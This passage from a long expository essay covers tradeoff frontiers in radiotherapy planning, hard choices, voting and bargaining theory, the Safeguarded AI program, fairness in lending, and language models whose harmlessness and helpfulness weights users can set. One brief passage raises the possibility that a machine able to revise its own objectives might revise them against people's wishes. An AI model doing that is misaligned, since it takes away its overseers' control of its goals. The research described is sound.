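The clinicians then saw the frontiers as well as the plans, and both groups consistently chose plans with only 0.5 to 1 percent underdosing, which is outside the range they had rated best. They may have learned from the frontier how little the rectum gained from further underdosing, or its shape may simply have drawn them to one spot. Showing the frontier had a larger effect than the difference between the professions. Measured from the middle of each range, the oncologists' and physicists' preferences were 1.5 percentage points apart, while the oncologists' preference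 moved by 2.5 points once they saw the frontier.

Members of the same profession disagree too. In *Evaluation of deep learning‐based automated radiotherapy planning for early‐stage lung cancer*, two oncologists compared automated and manual plans for 16 cases. The first oncologist preferred the automated plan in ten cases and the second in six, and they made opposite choices in four. Howard and colleagues report that oncologists in a 2021 study by Cagni, Botti and colleagues, *Variations in Head and Neck Treatment Plan Quality Assessment*, agreed with one another no better than with physicists. Individual clinicians also gave inconsistent scores.

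This weakens the argument for navigation somewhat, because some of the variation between navigated plans will reflect who did the navigating rather than what the patient needed. *A new strategy for volumetric-modulated arc therapy planning* also warns that the results depend on the physician's experience. A wish-list removes that variation, but only by making one group's compromise the standard.

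### The selected plan and the delivered plan

The plan a physician selects with the sliders may not be exactly the plan that is delivered. Most navigation software blends idealized beams, but the machine shapes real ones with movable metal leaves, so the software must then convert the blend into a series of leaf openings and recalculate the dose. Fredriksson and Bokrantz (2013), in *Deliverable navigation for multicriteria IMRT treatment planning*, point out that the converted plan may be unacceptable even if the selected one was acceptable. The physician then has to navigate again, although navigation was meant to end this kind of repetition.

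In 2016, Kyroudi and colleagues found that deliverable plans differed from the plans clinicians had selected, in ways that could compromise the clinicians' choices. *Comparative Study of Eclipse and RayStation Multi-Criteria Optimization-Based Prostate Radiotherapy Treatment Planning* (Wong, Leung and colleagues, 2024) cites this finding and tests whether newer software has fixed the problem. The researchers converted 125 plans for 25 prostate patients into deliverable plans in each of two commercial systems. Conversion lowered the dose that nearly all of the target receives by an average of 0.9 percent in Eclipse and raised it by 3.6 percent in RayStation. The dose to the rectum fell by about 2 percent in both.

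The RayStation screen showed worse values for both objectives than the converted plans achieved. For one patient, the plans on the screen left the target as much as 7.1 percent below the prescribed dose, beyond the acceptable limit of 5 percent. After conversion, the shortfall was at most 5 percent. A physician who trusted the screen would have rejected acceptable plans.

Errors in the other direction are more dangerous. In Howard and colleagues' study, mean doses changed by at most 0.7 Gy, but maximum doses changed by up to 1.8 Gy. For one patient this pushed the dose near the spinal cord over its limit, and the planner had to start again.

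Howard and colleagues also computed the frontier ten times for one patient with identical settings. Seven runs showed that a dose goal for the swallowing muscles was achievable, and three showed that it was not. The researchers suspect that randomness in the optimizer caused the difference. One of the main attractions of a frontier is that it shows people what is impossible, but a physician who saw one of the three bad runs would have given up on a goal that the software could meet.

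Engineers can avoid the conversion problem by blending only plans that the machine can already deliver. Fredriksson and Bokrantz describe an earlier method that blends two or three such plans at a time. It needs more leaf openings, and in a test with eight objectives its results were about 10 percent worse with two plans and 5 percent worse with three. Another method makes all the plans share the same openings, which keeps treatment short but lowers the plans' quality. Fredriksson and Bokrantz's own method shares some openings and leaves others free.

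Wish-list plans need converting too (*Enhancing Radiotherapy for Locally Advanced Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Patients with iCE*), but no physician has to choose among them beforehand.

### What the dose measures leave out

Both approaches use the same dose measures as proxies for what patients care about. Craft says that the probabilities of curing the tumor and of harming each organ would be more useful, but that clinics rarely use them because they lack the data. Even those probabilities would be a simplification because they treat organs separately, when the dose to the heart, for instance, helps predict inflammation of the lungs. Breedveld and colleagues add that nobody knows how sensitive a particular patient's organs are to radiation.

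A lower dose may therefore make little difference to the patient. Howard and colleagues compare their results with the DARS clinical trial, which reduced the dose to the two groups of swallowing muscles by 7.5 and 21.4 Gy. Patients' scores on a swallowing questionnaire rose by 7.2 points, short of the trial's ten-point threshold for a meaningful improvement. Navigation achieved much smaller dose reductions, so its effect on swallowing may be modest.

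The choice of objectives also matters here, as it did for reservoirs and transit plans. Wong and colleagues used tradeoff sliders for only two objectives, the dose to the target and the dose to the rectum. Eclipse did better than RayStation on both, but it gave higher doses to the bladder, small bowel and hip joints, which had ordinary planning goals but no slider. A comparison based only on the two sliders would have missed this. Craft warns that researchers neglect the choice of objectives and constraints because it isn't a challenging mathematical problem, although it has "dramatic downstream effects".

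### Why this is a favorable case

Craft favors letting each clinic choose its method by type of cancer. A fixed procedure promotes consistent quality, while navigation lets a physician respond to an unusual tumor or medical history. Later evidence mostly supports this. Fixed priorities work well for common cancers, and navigation seems most worthwhile when a patient differs from the patients the clinic used to set its priorities.

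Both methods are easier to use in radiotherapy than in many other fields. A clinic sees the same types of cancer repeatedly, so it can tune a wish-list on former patients and check it on others before relying on it. The people choosing are trained, and they largely agree on which doses to measure and which limits to respect. The differences between the final options are also often small. In Müller and colleagues' study, physicians considered every plan clinically acceptable, including the ones they didn't prefer.

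However, the patient is usually not the person choosing. Craft notes that whether a better chance of cure is worth a higher risk of complications depends on what the patient wants. Howard and colleagues suggest that oncologists could use the sliders to discuss this with patients, but patients weren't asked to choose in any of these comparisons. The researchers also judged plans by dose or by clinicians' opinions, and didn't follow patients to see who did better.

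A city choosing a transit network has few of these advantages. It can't tune its priorities on ten earlier networks, its councillors may never have made such a decision before, and no professional standard sets a limit on how many homes can be demolished.

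## Choices that no single weighting settles: incomparable values and several deciders

Suppose a councillor has studied the invented transit plans for months, knows every figure, and still thinks neither B nor D is better. D is eight minutes faster and B is £800 million cheaper. The section on how people choose described a council with this view as valuing the two plans about equally. Philosophers have a test for whether that description is right.

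### The small-improvement test

Suppose the engineers find a way to build D for £40 million less. If the councillor had considered B and D exactly equal, any improvement to D would make it the better plan. But the councillor may well remain undecided, in which case the two plans were never equal, even though neither was better.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, calls such options incommensurable and a choice between them a hard choice. Standard decision theory rules them out through the completeness axiom, under which, for any two options, either one is better or they are equal. Wang's main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Learning that he could contribute slightly more to the war than he had thought would probably not have settled his choice.

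Some philosophers think that in every hard choice, either one option is better or the two are equal, and people just don't know which of these is true. Wang replies that the student could have predicted every consequence of both options and still found the choice hard. So ignorance of the consequences isn't the whole explanation, but the student might still not have known how much each consequence mattered.

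The philosopher Ruth Chang argues instead that the options are "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Chang's 2002 argument uses a chain of small steps. A version of D with a mean journey of 90 minutes would be plainly worse than B. Its journey could then be shortened by one second at a time until it reached D's 33 minutes. According to Chang, no step that small could make two comparable plans incomparable. So B and D must be comparable, and if neither is better and they aren't equal, some fourth relation must hold between them. Critics object that the same reasoning would prove that a heap of sand stays a heap as its grains are removed one at a time.

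The label affects what people should do next. A coin toss is a reasonable way to break a tie, but Chang thinks it is never quite appropriate between options on a par, and that a person ought to commit to one of them instead. Wang accepts a coin toss for a minor hard choice, such as whether to holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but not for one like the student's.

### Whether a frontier leaves hard choices open

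A weighted sum can't represent a hard choice, because it gives every plan a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is lower. A frontier may seem better suited to hard choices, since the computer doesn't rank the plans on it.

This is only partly right, because the frontier leaves easy choices open as well as hard ones, and people can't tell from it which are which. If dominance is the only basis for comparison, every pair of plans on the frontier passes the small-improvement test. The cheaper D still doesn't dominate B, for example. D and E pass the test too, but a council that values a minute at about £100 million can easily choose D, because E costs another £550 million for each minute it saves. Wang's extreme example is a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other, but nobody would find the choice hard. Options that a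 person values exactly equally can also lie on the frontier together.

Wang objects that the usual software has no step that identifies the hard choices. Wang doesn't fault Pareto optimization for this, because its purpose is to discard dominated options.

Incommensurability also affects what an observer can learn from a choice. In the opening section's example, a council that picks D over B pays £100 million for each minute saved. If the plans are incommensurable, the pick doesn't reveal a price that the council would stand by. The council could pick B next month, even over the cheaper version of D, without having changed its values. Wang lists three explanations for choosing Lisbon over Barcelona: the traveler preferred it, picked it arbitrarily, or came to prefer it while deliberating. The recorded choice is the same in each case, so a system that estimates weights from past choices, as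 some interactive methods do, would treat all three as evidence of a preference.

### Several weightings at once

Wang suggests a way for software to recognize hard choices, based on an idea from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. On their account, two options are incommensurable when it is permissible to prefer either one. The software would contain many weighted sums, each with slightly different but permissible weights. It would prefer an option that scored highest on every sum, and would treat the choice as hard if different options scored highest on different sums.

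In the invented example with cost and journey time, suppose the council considers any value from £90 million to £120 million a minute reasonable. B is best up to £100 million and D is best above it, so the choice between them is hard. A, C, E and F aren't best at any value in the range, so the council has two plans to consider instead of the five on the frontier. Cutting the price of D by £40 million leaves the choice hard, because B is still best at £90 million a minute. Cutting it by £100 million makes D best throughout the range. This matches how people respond to small and large improvements.

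Somebody has to set the range, and if it started at £80 million, A would join the list. Naming a range is easier than naming one figure, but the council would again be judging the tradeoff before seeing the options. The method also can't find C, for the same reason a single weighted sum can't.

Wang distinguishes this proposal from robust optimization, which also uses a range of weights but assumes that one set is correct but unknown. The difference matters to the council because more research might settle an uncertainty but won't settle a hard choice. The software would produce the same output in both cases, so a person would have to say whether the weightings disagree because the correct one is unknown or because the choice is hard. The proposal is conceptual, and Wang doesn't test it.

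### When asking a person is enough

Chang argues that an AI system facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. The system would first have to recognize which choices are hard, but if it stopped whenever two options were both non-dominated, it would stop nearly every time.

Wang argues that even if a machine could recognize hard cases perfectly, asking a person about them often isn't practical. An automated car repeatedly decides how to divide small risks among its passengers, other drivers and pedestrians. If it handed every hard case to a person, it would be useless and probably dangerous. The alternatives are for the machine to pick at random or to resolve the choice itself, which for Wang means coming to prefer one option through deliberation, as people do when they reconsider their priorities. A machine could do that only by changing its own objectives. Wang knows of no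 technology that lets machines do this as people do, and points out that a machine able to revise its objectives might revise them in ways nobody wants.

Wang's claim that AI agents can't recognize hard choices applies to agents built as optimizers, such as the route planner in a car. Language models can label a choice as hard and explain why. Wang doesn't count such labeling as facing the choice, and doubts that anyone could train a model to do it reliably, because records of human behavior rarely show whether a choice was hard or a tie. But that distinction matters little for deciding when to consult a person, since consulting someone about a tie wastes only a few minutes.

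People can also make the hard choice in advance by setting a policy. Wang describes a study by Bertsimas and colleagues of how far a donated liver should travel. Wider sharing gives the sickest patients more equal access across the country, but the organs travel farther. The researchers simulated hundreds of allocation policies using American transplant records and plotted the frontier across outcomes including total deaths, regional inequality and transport distance. Each policy is a formula, such as medical urgency minus a penalty for distance. Policymakers choose one formula, which then ranks patients whenever a liver becomes available.

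The same arrangement could work for self-driving cars, where engineers currently use test scenarios to tune the weights on competing goals. Officials could instead compare several driving policies by the injuries, delays and discomfort each would cause over a million journeys. But they would be comparing totals, and the weighted formula would still decide each particular case.

### Arrow's theorem

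So far we have treated the council as a single decider. Real councils have members who disagree, and a frontier doesn't determine which of them gets to choose.

When several people decide, a majority vote may not settle the choice. Suppose three councillors vote on plans C, D and F. The one who cares only about cost ranks them C, D, F, the one who cares only about journey time ranks them D, F, C, and the one who cares only about demolished homes ranks them F, C, D. C beats D by two votes to one, D beats F by two to one, and F beats C by two to one. This is the same cycle that appeared when relaxed dominance eliminated all three plans. Whichever plan is chosen, two of the three councillors prefer the same alternative to it.

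The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem isn't specific to majority voting. Take at least three options and at least two people, each of whom ranks all the options, with ties allowed. Arrow looked for a rule that turns these rankings into one consistent ranking for the group and meets four conditions:

1. The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
2. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
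3. How the group ranks two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a person whose preference between any two options always becomes the group's.

No such rule exists. Majority voting meets the last three conditions, but it can produce circles and so doesn't always give a consistent ranking.

Dominance meets all four of Arrow's conditions if we treat each person's ranking as an objective. His theorem doesn't apply because it requires the group to rank every pair of options, and dominance leaves most pairs unranked. The frontier therefore gives up completeness, the same axiom that fails when one person faces a hard choice.

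The theorem also applies to criteria, with cost, journey time and homes in place of the three councillors. Any rule that uses only the plans' rankings on each criterion must break one of the conditions. A lexicographic rule, for instance, makes its first criterion a dictator. The theorem does not apply to a weighted sum, which uses amounts, such as £300 million or seven minutes, and not just rankings. But a weighted sum needs weights, and the theorem does not show how to choose them.

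Voting can still work when people's preferences have some structure. Suppose the city considers only cost and journey time, and five councillors value each minute saved at £70 million, £90 million, £120 million, £200 million and £600 million. Their favorites are A, B, D, D and E. D is the favorite of the councillor with the middle valuation, and it beats each of the other plans in a head-to-head vote. With two objectives and a fixed price per minute for each councillor, an odd number of councillors never produces a circle. Arrow's first condition no longer applies, because nobody has a ranking such as A first, E second and D last. With a third objective, circles can return.

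AI researchers now use this theory to study how companies train models on human judgments. Annotators typically pick the better of two responses, and training treats their answers as evidence of a single shared opinion. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys work that treats the answers as votes instead and reports conditions under which some training methods provably violate desirable properties of a voting rule.

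### Bargaining over the frontier

Another approach is to calculate a fair compromise. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for two parties who can reach an agreement or walk away. Let $v_p(x)$ be party $p$'s satisfaction with outcome $x$, and let $d_p$ be its satisfaction if the talks fail, which economists call the disagreement point. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains,

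$$\prod_p \big(v_p(x) - d_p\big),$$

among the outcomes that leave neither party worse off than no agreement.

Nash derived the formula from four requirements. No other outcome should be better for one party without being worse for the other. Parties in identical positions should gain equally. Measuring a party's satisfaction on a different scale shouldn't change the outcome. Removing outcomes the parties wouldn't have agreed on shouldn't change it either. If the parties can also agree on lotteries between outcomes, the product is the only formula that meets all four requirements.

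Suppose a treasury cares only about the cost of the invented plans and the riders care only about journey time. Each party's satisfaction runs from 0 for the worst value on the original frontier to 1 for the best, and if talks fail, both score 0. The last two columns add residents who care only about demolished homes.

| Plan (invented) | Treasury | Riders | Product of two | Residents | Product of three |
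| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.79 | 0.000 |
| B | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.313 | 0.42 | 0.130 |
| C | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.264 | 0.96 | **0.253** |
| D | 0.44 | 0.88 | **0.388** | 0.31 | 0.121 |
| E | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.000 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| F | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.233 | 1.00 | 0.233 |

With two parties, D has the largest product. A lottery with a 25 percent chance of B and a 75 percent chance of D has a slightly larger product, 0.398. On average it costs £3.2 billion and gives a mean journey of 35 minutes, though the city would end up with either B or D.

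The formula has resolved the tradeoff inside the system, just as a weighted sum would, although nobody had to weigh pounds against minutes. It may be fairer than a weighted sum, but it gives the council a single answer instead of a list of options to choose from.

The answer also depends heavily on who takes part in the talks and what happens if they fail. If residents join as a third party, the best single plan becomes C, which demolishes 40 homes instead of 350, and D falls to fourth. If the riders instead send two delegations with identical interests, their interests count twice and the Nash solution becomes D with certainty. Now suppose that if the talks fail, a coin toss decides whether the treasury or the riders get their favorite plan. Each party then expects a satisfaction of 0.5 from failure, and no single plan gives both of them more than that, so the Nash solution becomes an even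 chance of B or D.

Other formulas give different answers. Maximizing the satisfaction of the less satisfied party would select C from the single plans, even without the residents. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues more generally that equal weighting, consensus and helping the worst-off each encode a different moral priority, so knowing what everyone wants doesn't determine what an AI system should do when it serves people with different views.

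### Safety proposals that bargain

Some proposals for making powerful AI safe include a bargaining step of this kind. David Dalrymple (davidad) proposed one, the Open Agency Architecture, in 2022. Under this plan, people and AI systems would build a formal model of the world, state what must not happen in it, and train an AI whose behavior they can prove acceptable within the model. In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie explain that the system would generate several policies and calculate how well each one serves every stakeholder, and that a "bargaining solver" would then choose which policy to adopt.

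In a 2023 roadmap for the project, Turan, Collins and colleagues describe the calculation. First, an optimizer lists every Pareto-optimal decision, or a dense sample of them. Then a second program gives each decision $x$ on the list a probability $q_x$ and looks for the probabilities that maximize

$$\prod_p \Big(\sum_x q_x\, v_p(x) - d_p\Big).$$

The lotteries fill the dents in the frontier, as mixing bus policies did in an earlier section. Dalrymple had written code for two parties in which a randomly chosen dictator sets the disagreement point, like the coin toss in the transit example.

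Here people contribute before the computer finds the frontier, instead of choosing from it afterwards, and the frontier is only an intermediate step. In the simplest version, Turan and colleagues would ask participants which features of a decision they care about, translate each feature into a measure, and have participants weight the measures. Fairness, for instance, might become the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. The bargain would therefore rest on stated weights, which experiments have found to be unreliable. The first uses they propose are modest, such as participatory budgeting and the allocation of research funding, where participants could see a bad result and object.

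Kolly and Segerie criticize the plan for offering a political bargain instead of a way to specify what an AI should aim for. They ask who the stakeholders would be (countries, religions, companies or future generations, for example), who would represent them, how much weight each would get, and how anyone would measure their gains and losses. The transit example suggests that these questions can matter more than the choice of formula, since including the residents changed the plan and splitting the riders changed the odds.

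Dalrymple went on to lead Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. In October 2024, ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million for work on the program's social and political side. The call covered, among other topics, bargaining solutions for stakeholders with irreconcilable differences. One example was a framework that would explore the Pareto frontier with multi-objective reinforcement learning and find a policy that implements the bargain in a reasonable number of steps.

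The program has since shifted its focus to tools for mathematical modeling and verification. In the May 2026 thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI progressed faster than expected and that international agreement on the original safety scheme had become less likely. The thesis still lists collecting and aggregating preferences as an open challenge, including quantitative bargaining when information about people's preferences is incomplete.

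### Narrowing the options by consent

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists six teams funded under the 2024 call, most of which work on related subjects, such as AI that follows the law or verification that protects privacy. The team most concerned with combining preferences, led by Markus Brill, has produced work closer to a frontier than to a bargain. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) look for rules that decide which options a society consents to, and leave the final choice among them to a later stage. *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, another 2026 paper with ARIA support, is about lotteries that everyone would accept.

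In the rules that Dong and colleagues study, each person reports how much they value each option and which options they find acceptable. An option can fail for three reasons: too few people accept it, it imposes too much on a minority, or a clearly better option exists. A simple majority threshold excludes options that too few people accept, but it doesn't protect minorities. A rule that lets every group block a share of the options equal to its share of the population does protect them, but it can let through options that hardly anyone accepts.

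Their preferred compromise is the approval-weighted veto core. Let $s_c$ be the number of people who accept option $c$. A group $S$ can block $c$ if all its members find $c$ unacceptable and

$$\frac{|S|}{s_c} > 1 - \mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the share of all the options that every member of the group prefers to $c$. A group can therefore block an option more easily if it is large, if few people accept the option, or if its members agree that most of the alternatives are better.

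Suppose 20 out of 100 citizens judge the six transit plans only by demolished homes and find D and E unacceptable, while the other 80 accept every plan. The left side is 20/80, or 0.25. The 20 prefer all five other plans to E, so the right side is 1/6, which is below 0.25, and they can block E. They prefer only four plans to D, so the right side is 1/3, which is above 0.25, and they cannot block D. Blocking D would take 26 such citizens. A minority of $s$ people out of $n$ can always block a share $s/(n-s)$ of the options, and no option passes unless at least half the population accepts it.

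Dong and colleagues tested the rules on five datasets. One had 319 cases in which annotators ranked four AI responses to an ethical question. Another had 60 cases, each combining 301 people's priorities for allocating kidneys with 100 randomly generated recipients. The majority threshold let through options that a minority had a strong claim to block in 50 of the 319 AI cases and 37 of the 60 kidney cases. The purely proportional rule let through options that fewer than half the voters accepted in 52 of the AI cases and all 60 kidney cases. The approval-weighted rule let through neither kind of option.

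Its lists can still be long. When the researchers added a test that removes options if clearly better ones exist, the kidney lists shrank to little more than one recipient on average, which leaves little to decide at the later stage.

The outcome under these rules also depends on which plans are put to a vote. If someone adds two plans that demolish even more homes than E, the 20 citizens prefer only five of the eight plans to E. The right side rises to 0.375, so they can no longer block E. Removing dominated plans first would prevent the crudest forms of this manipulation, but the organizers of a vote could still weaken a minority's veto by adding plans that are cheap or fast. Dong and colleagues assume that people report their views honestly and leave strategic behavior to future work.

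Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that the public should have a say much earlier, including on whether to build a system at all, what data to use and what the system should optimize. They add that how much weight each group gets should itself be decided democratically. That would address Kolly and Segerie's objection in principle, though somebody has to decide who takes part in the first vote.

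### Accuracy and fairness

Governments and companies face a version of this problem when they use algorithms to grant loans or select job applicants. The most accurate algorithm may make more mistakes about one group than another, and reducing that difference may lower overall accuracy. In *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth argue for calculating the frontier between accuracy and fairness and letting society choose a point on it, because they think science can't determine which point is right.

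The curve depends on how researchers measure fairness. In *First-See-Then-Design*, Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) used a well-known set of German credit records to study a lender's loan decisions. They plotted the lender's expected profit against a measure of how the decisions affect different groups of applicants. An egalitarian measure adds up the differences in benefit between groups, while a measure based on the philosopher John Rawls counts only the benefit to the worst-off group.

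Under the Rawlsian measure, the lender could do well on fairness and keep about 98 percent of its maximum profit if it could set a different credit threshold for each group. Eliminating unfairness under the egalitarian measure left it with less than 75 percent. Officials who saw only one measure's chart might conclude that fairness costs the lender very little or a lot, depending on the measure.

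The measures can also rank the same policies in opposite orders. Suppose one lending policy gives two groups benefits of 10 and 6, and another gives both groups 5. The egalitarian measure ranks the second policy higher, although both groups are worse off under it. If the lender's profit is the same under both policies, the second would be on an egalitarian frontier and the first might not be. Applying the remedy from the opening section, by listing each group's benefit as a separate objective, would prevent this.

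Another problem with the usual charts of accuracy against fairness is that they measure predictions rather than effects on people. A wrongly refused loan, for example, may do more harm to an applicant with no other source of credit. Gupta and colleagues took the policies on the prediction frontier and recalculated their effects on profit and welfare. These policies covered only a small part of the available range, and many were worse than policies chosen directly for their effects.

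The frontier also depends on which policies the lender may use. Separate thresholds for each group gave better tradeoffs than a shared one in nearly all comparisons, but the law may forbid them. Making decisions partly at random near the threshold often helped under the egalitarian measure, for the same reason that mixing bus policies did, but applicants might reasonably object to being refused a loan by chance.

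Even with a suitable measure, a frontier calculated from past cases may not hold for new ones. In hospital data on sepsis, using the egalitarian measure and a common threshold, a score for the range of available tradeoffs fell from 0.97 on the patients used to select the policies to 0.16 on other patients. A hospital that relied on the first figure would have expected far more room for compromise than it had.

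Gupta and colleagues want the people affected to examine these charts together before anyone sets a fairness rule. They don't propose a way to choose if a lender and its applicants want different points on the curve. Unless a regulator requires otherwise, the lender will probably choose both the chart to draw and the point to pick.

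## Language models that take the weights as an input

Companies that develop language models also pick a point on a frontier, usually for everyone who will use the model. A developer may want the model's answers to be helpful, harmless and brief, but these goals can conflict, for example when the only harmless reply to a dangerous request is a refusal. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard training settles such conflicts with one average preference, which the developer chooses. Several research groups are instead building models that accept a list of weights with each request, so that the user can set the balance.

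### Scores for helpfulness and harmlessness

Developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their picks. If $r(x,y)$ is its score for answer $y$ to request $x$, the predicted probability that annotators prefer $y$ to $y'$ is

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

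For example, a lead of two points means a probability of 88 percent. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score well.

A developer with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness can train on a weighted sum of the two scores. The simplest way to offer a choice is to train a separate model for each set of weights, but this takes a lot of computing. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) needed 102 hours on a graphics processor to cover 11 settings.

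### Blending the parameters of trained models

In 2023 Ramé and colleagues proposed a cheaper method called rewarded soups:

1. The developer copies one starting model for each objective and trains each copy on that objective alone.
2. When a user supplies weights, the software averages the copies' parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, in those proportions.
3. The averaged model writes the answer.

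If $\theta^{(m)}$ stands for the parameters of the copy trained on objective $m$, the blend is

$$\theta(w) = \sum_m w_m\, \theta^{(m)}.$$

A language model halfway between two others may not behave like a compromise between them, unlike a blend of two radiotherapy plans. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) tested this with a small model that summarizes Reddit posts, using summary quality and faithfulness to the post as objectives. They measured hypervolume, which for two objectives is the area of the graph that a set of results dominates, down to a fixed reference point. Blends of the two specialized models reached 0.75, while models trained separately at intermediate weightings of the two objectives reached 3.76.

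In *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, Karouzos and Aletras (2026) train the parts together instead. Their method, LambdaMix, leaves the original model unchanged and gives each objective an adapter, a small set of additional parameters. At each training step, the method picks a weight for each objective, mixes the adapters in those proportions and generates a group of answers, so the adapters learn from answers they produced jointly. It scores every answer on every objective and combines the scores using the same weights.

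Both uses of the weights mattered. On Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, changing the weights moved the average helpfulness score by up to 1.93 points. When Karouzos and Aletras fixed either the adapter mixture or the score weights at half and half during training, changing the weights moved the score by less than 0.14 points.

### Putting the weights in the prompt

A single model can also read the weights as text. In Lee and colleagues' method, a request begins with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. During training, the computer draws weights $w$ from a distribution $p$, writes them into the prompt and rewards the answer with the weighted sum of its scores. Let $J_m(\theta, w)$ be the average score on objective $m$ when the model has parameters $\theta$ and the prompt contains $w$. Training then looks for

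$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\Big[\sum_m w_m\, J_m(\theta, w)\Big].$$

The weights in the prompt always match the weights in the reward, so the model gets a higher reward by adapting its answers to the prompt.

He and colleagues use a similar prompt but add a penalty when the average scores differ too much from the numbers in the prompt. The user's numbers therefore serve partly as weights and partly as a reference point.

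### Mixing predictions while the text is generated

Another design, multi-objective decoding, keeps the specialized models separate. Before each token, every model scores all the possible next tokens. The software adds up these scores using the user's weights and picks a token. Lee and colleagues note that every model has to run at every step, so two objectives take roughly twice as much computing as one.

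Suppose, in another invented example, that the harmless model favors opening with a refusal by 9 to 1, and the helpful model favors opening with an answer by 9 to 1. With weights of 80 and 20 percent, the mixture favors refusal by $9^{0.8} \times 9^{-0.2}$, or about 3.7 to 1. With equal weights, it refuses half the time and gives a full answer the other half, though a user who chose the middle setting probably wanted a careful answer.

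*MATO* (2026) presents a variant that adjusts the weights as the text develops. This variant gave a better frontier than other methods that need no extra training, including stating the weights in the prompt.

### Which weights to train on

When one model has to serve every setting, its behavior depends on which weights it is trained on. Suppose a change to the model raises the score by one point for 90 percent of the weights drawn and lowers it by one point for the other 10 percent. The average score rises by 0.8 points, so training favors the change even though some users get worse answers.

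Lee and colleagues found that no single distribution worked everywhere. Drawing mostly balanced weights was the best of three fixed choices for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humor and helpfulness, where the frontier collapsed. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore changes the distribution during training. It alternates between shifting the distribution towards weights on which the current model scores worst and training the model on weights drawn from the new distribution:

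$$\max_\theta \; \min_{p} \; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\Big[\sum_m w_m\, J_m(\theta, w)\Big].$$

A limit on how concentrated the distribution can become keeps the training from chasing a single setting.

They compared MAESTRO with rewarded soups and three other methods, all built on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023. Bone Soups trains copies of the model on mixtures of objectives, then blends the copies. Rewards-in-Context puts target scores in the prompt and trains by imitation. Panacea draws the weights from a fixed distribution and builds them into adapters. The table gives averages over five runs on BeaverTails, a collection of mostly harmful requests. "Worst setting" is each method's weighted score at the setting where it did worst.

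| Method | Hypervolume, harmless and helpful | Worst setting | Hypervolume, humorous and helpful | Worst setting | Training hours (harmless and helpful) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 5.54 | 0.35 | 18.5 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | 6.98 | 0.67 | at least 18.8 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 4.55 | −0.05 | 20.1 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 4.46 | 0.20 | 20.4 |
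| MAESTRO | **10.59** | **0.76** | **8.87** | **1.08** | **9.0** |

Nobody knows the true frontier for these tasks, so we can't say what fraction of it any method recovers. The best available comparison is with the models trained separately for each setting, which MAESTRO matched or beat. This result is a little suspicious, because with enough training a separate model should do at least as well in its setting as a shared one. The separate models had probably not reached the frontier, and MAESTRO may not have either.

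On Reddit summaries, MAESTRO and Bone Soups were practically tied, at 1.48 and 1.47. The two reward models barely conflict on this task, which leaves little to trade off. When Lee and colleagues used a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical answers at every setting.

### How reliably the answers follow the setting

A large hypervolume doesn't guarantee that users get what they ask for. de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) show this with game-playing agents in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*. In one battle game, an agent that ignored the weights had a hypervolume of 1.33, compared with 0.37 for one that used them. They propose checking each objective separately by correlating the ranking of its weights with the ranking of its results. In a version of Snake, the agent that used the weights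 had a correlation of 0.96 for one objective but −0.66 for another, so raising the second objective's weight generally made results on that objective worse.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* likewise judges a steerable language model by how faithfully its output follows the stated condition, because the output can change without changing in the requested way.

LambdaMix does fairly well on this test. Karouzos and Aletras tried 11 evenly spaced settings and counted how often raising an objective's weight lowered its average score. On Qwen3.5-9B, this happened once for helpfulness and never for harmlessness. A model trained to read the weights from its prompt had five such reversals, and its helpfulness score moved by only 0.30 points over the whole range. On math problems with formatting instructions, the larger Qwen3.6-27B had no reversals. As the weight on accuracy rose from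 0 to 1, correct answers increased from 47 to 95 percent and compliance with the instructions fell from 98 to 75 percent.

The prompt-reading model's narrow range seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' good results from prompts. The two papers used different models and training methods, and neither tested the other's method. LambdaMix wasn't best on every model; on Olmo 3 7B, a method that routes requests among separately trained adapters had a larger hypervolume on both tasks.

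These figures are averages over many requests, and the scores for a single request can follow a different pattern. When Karouzos and Aletras asked about manipulation techniques in marketing, the harmlessness score fell from 10.6 to 5.8 as the weight on harmlessness dropped from 1 to 0.5, but rose to 7.8 when the weight reached 0.

### Between the settings

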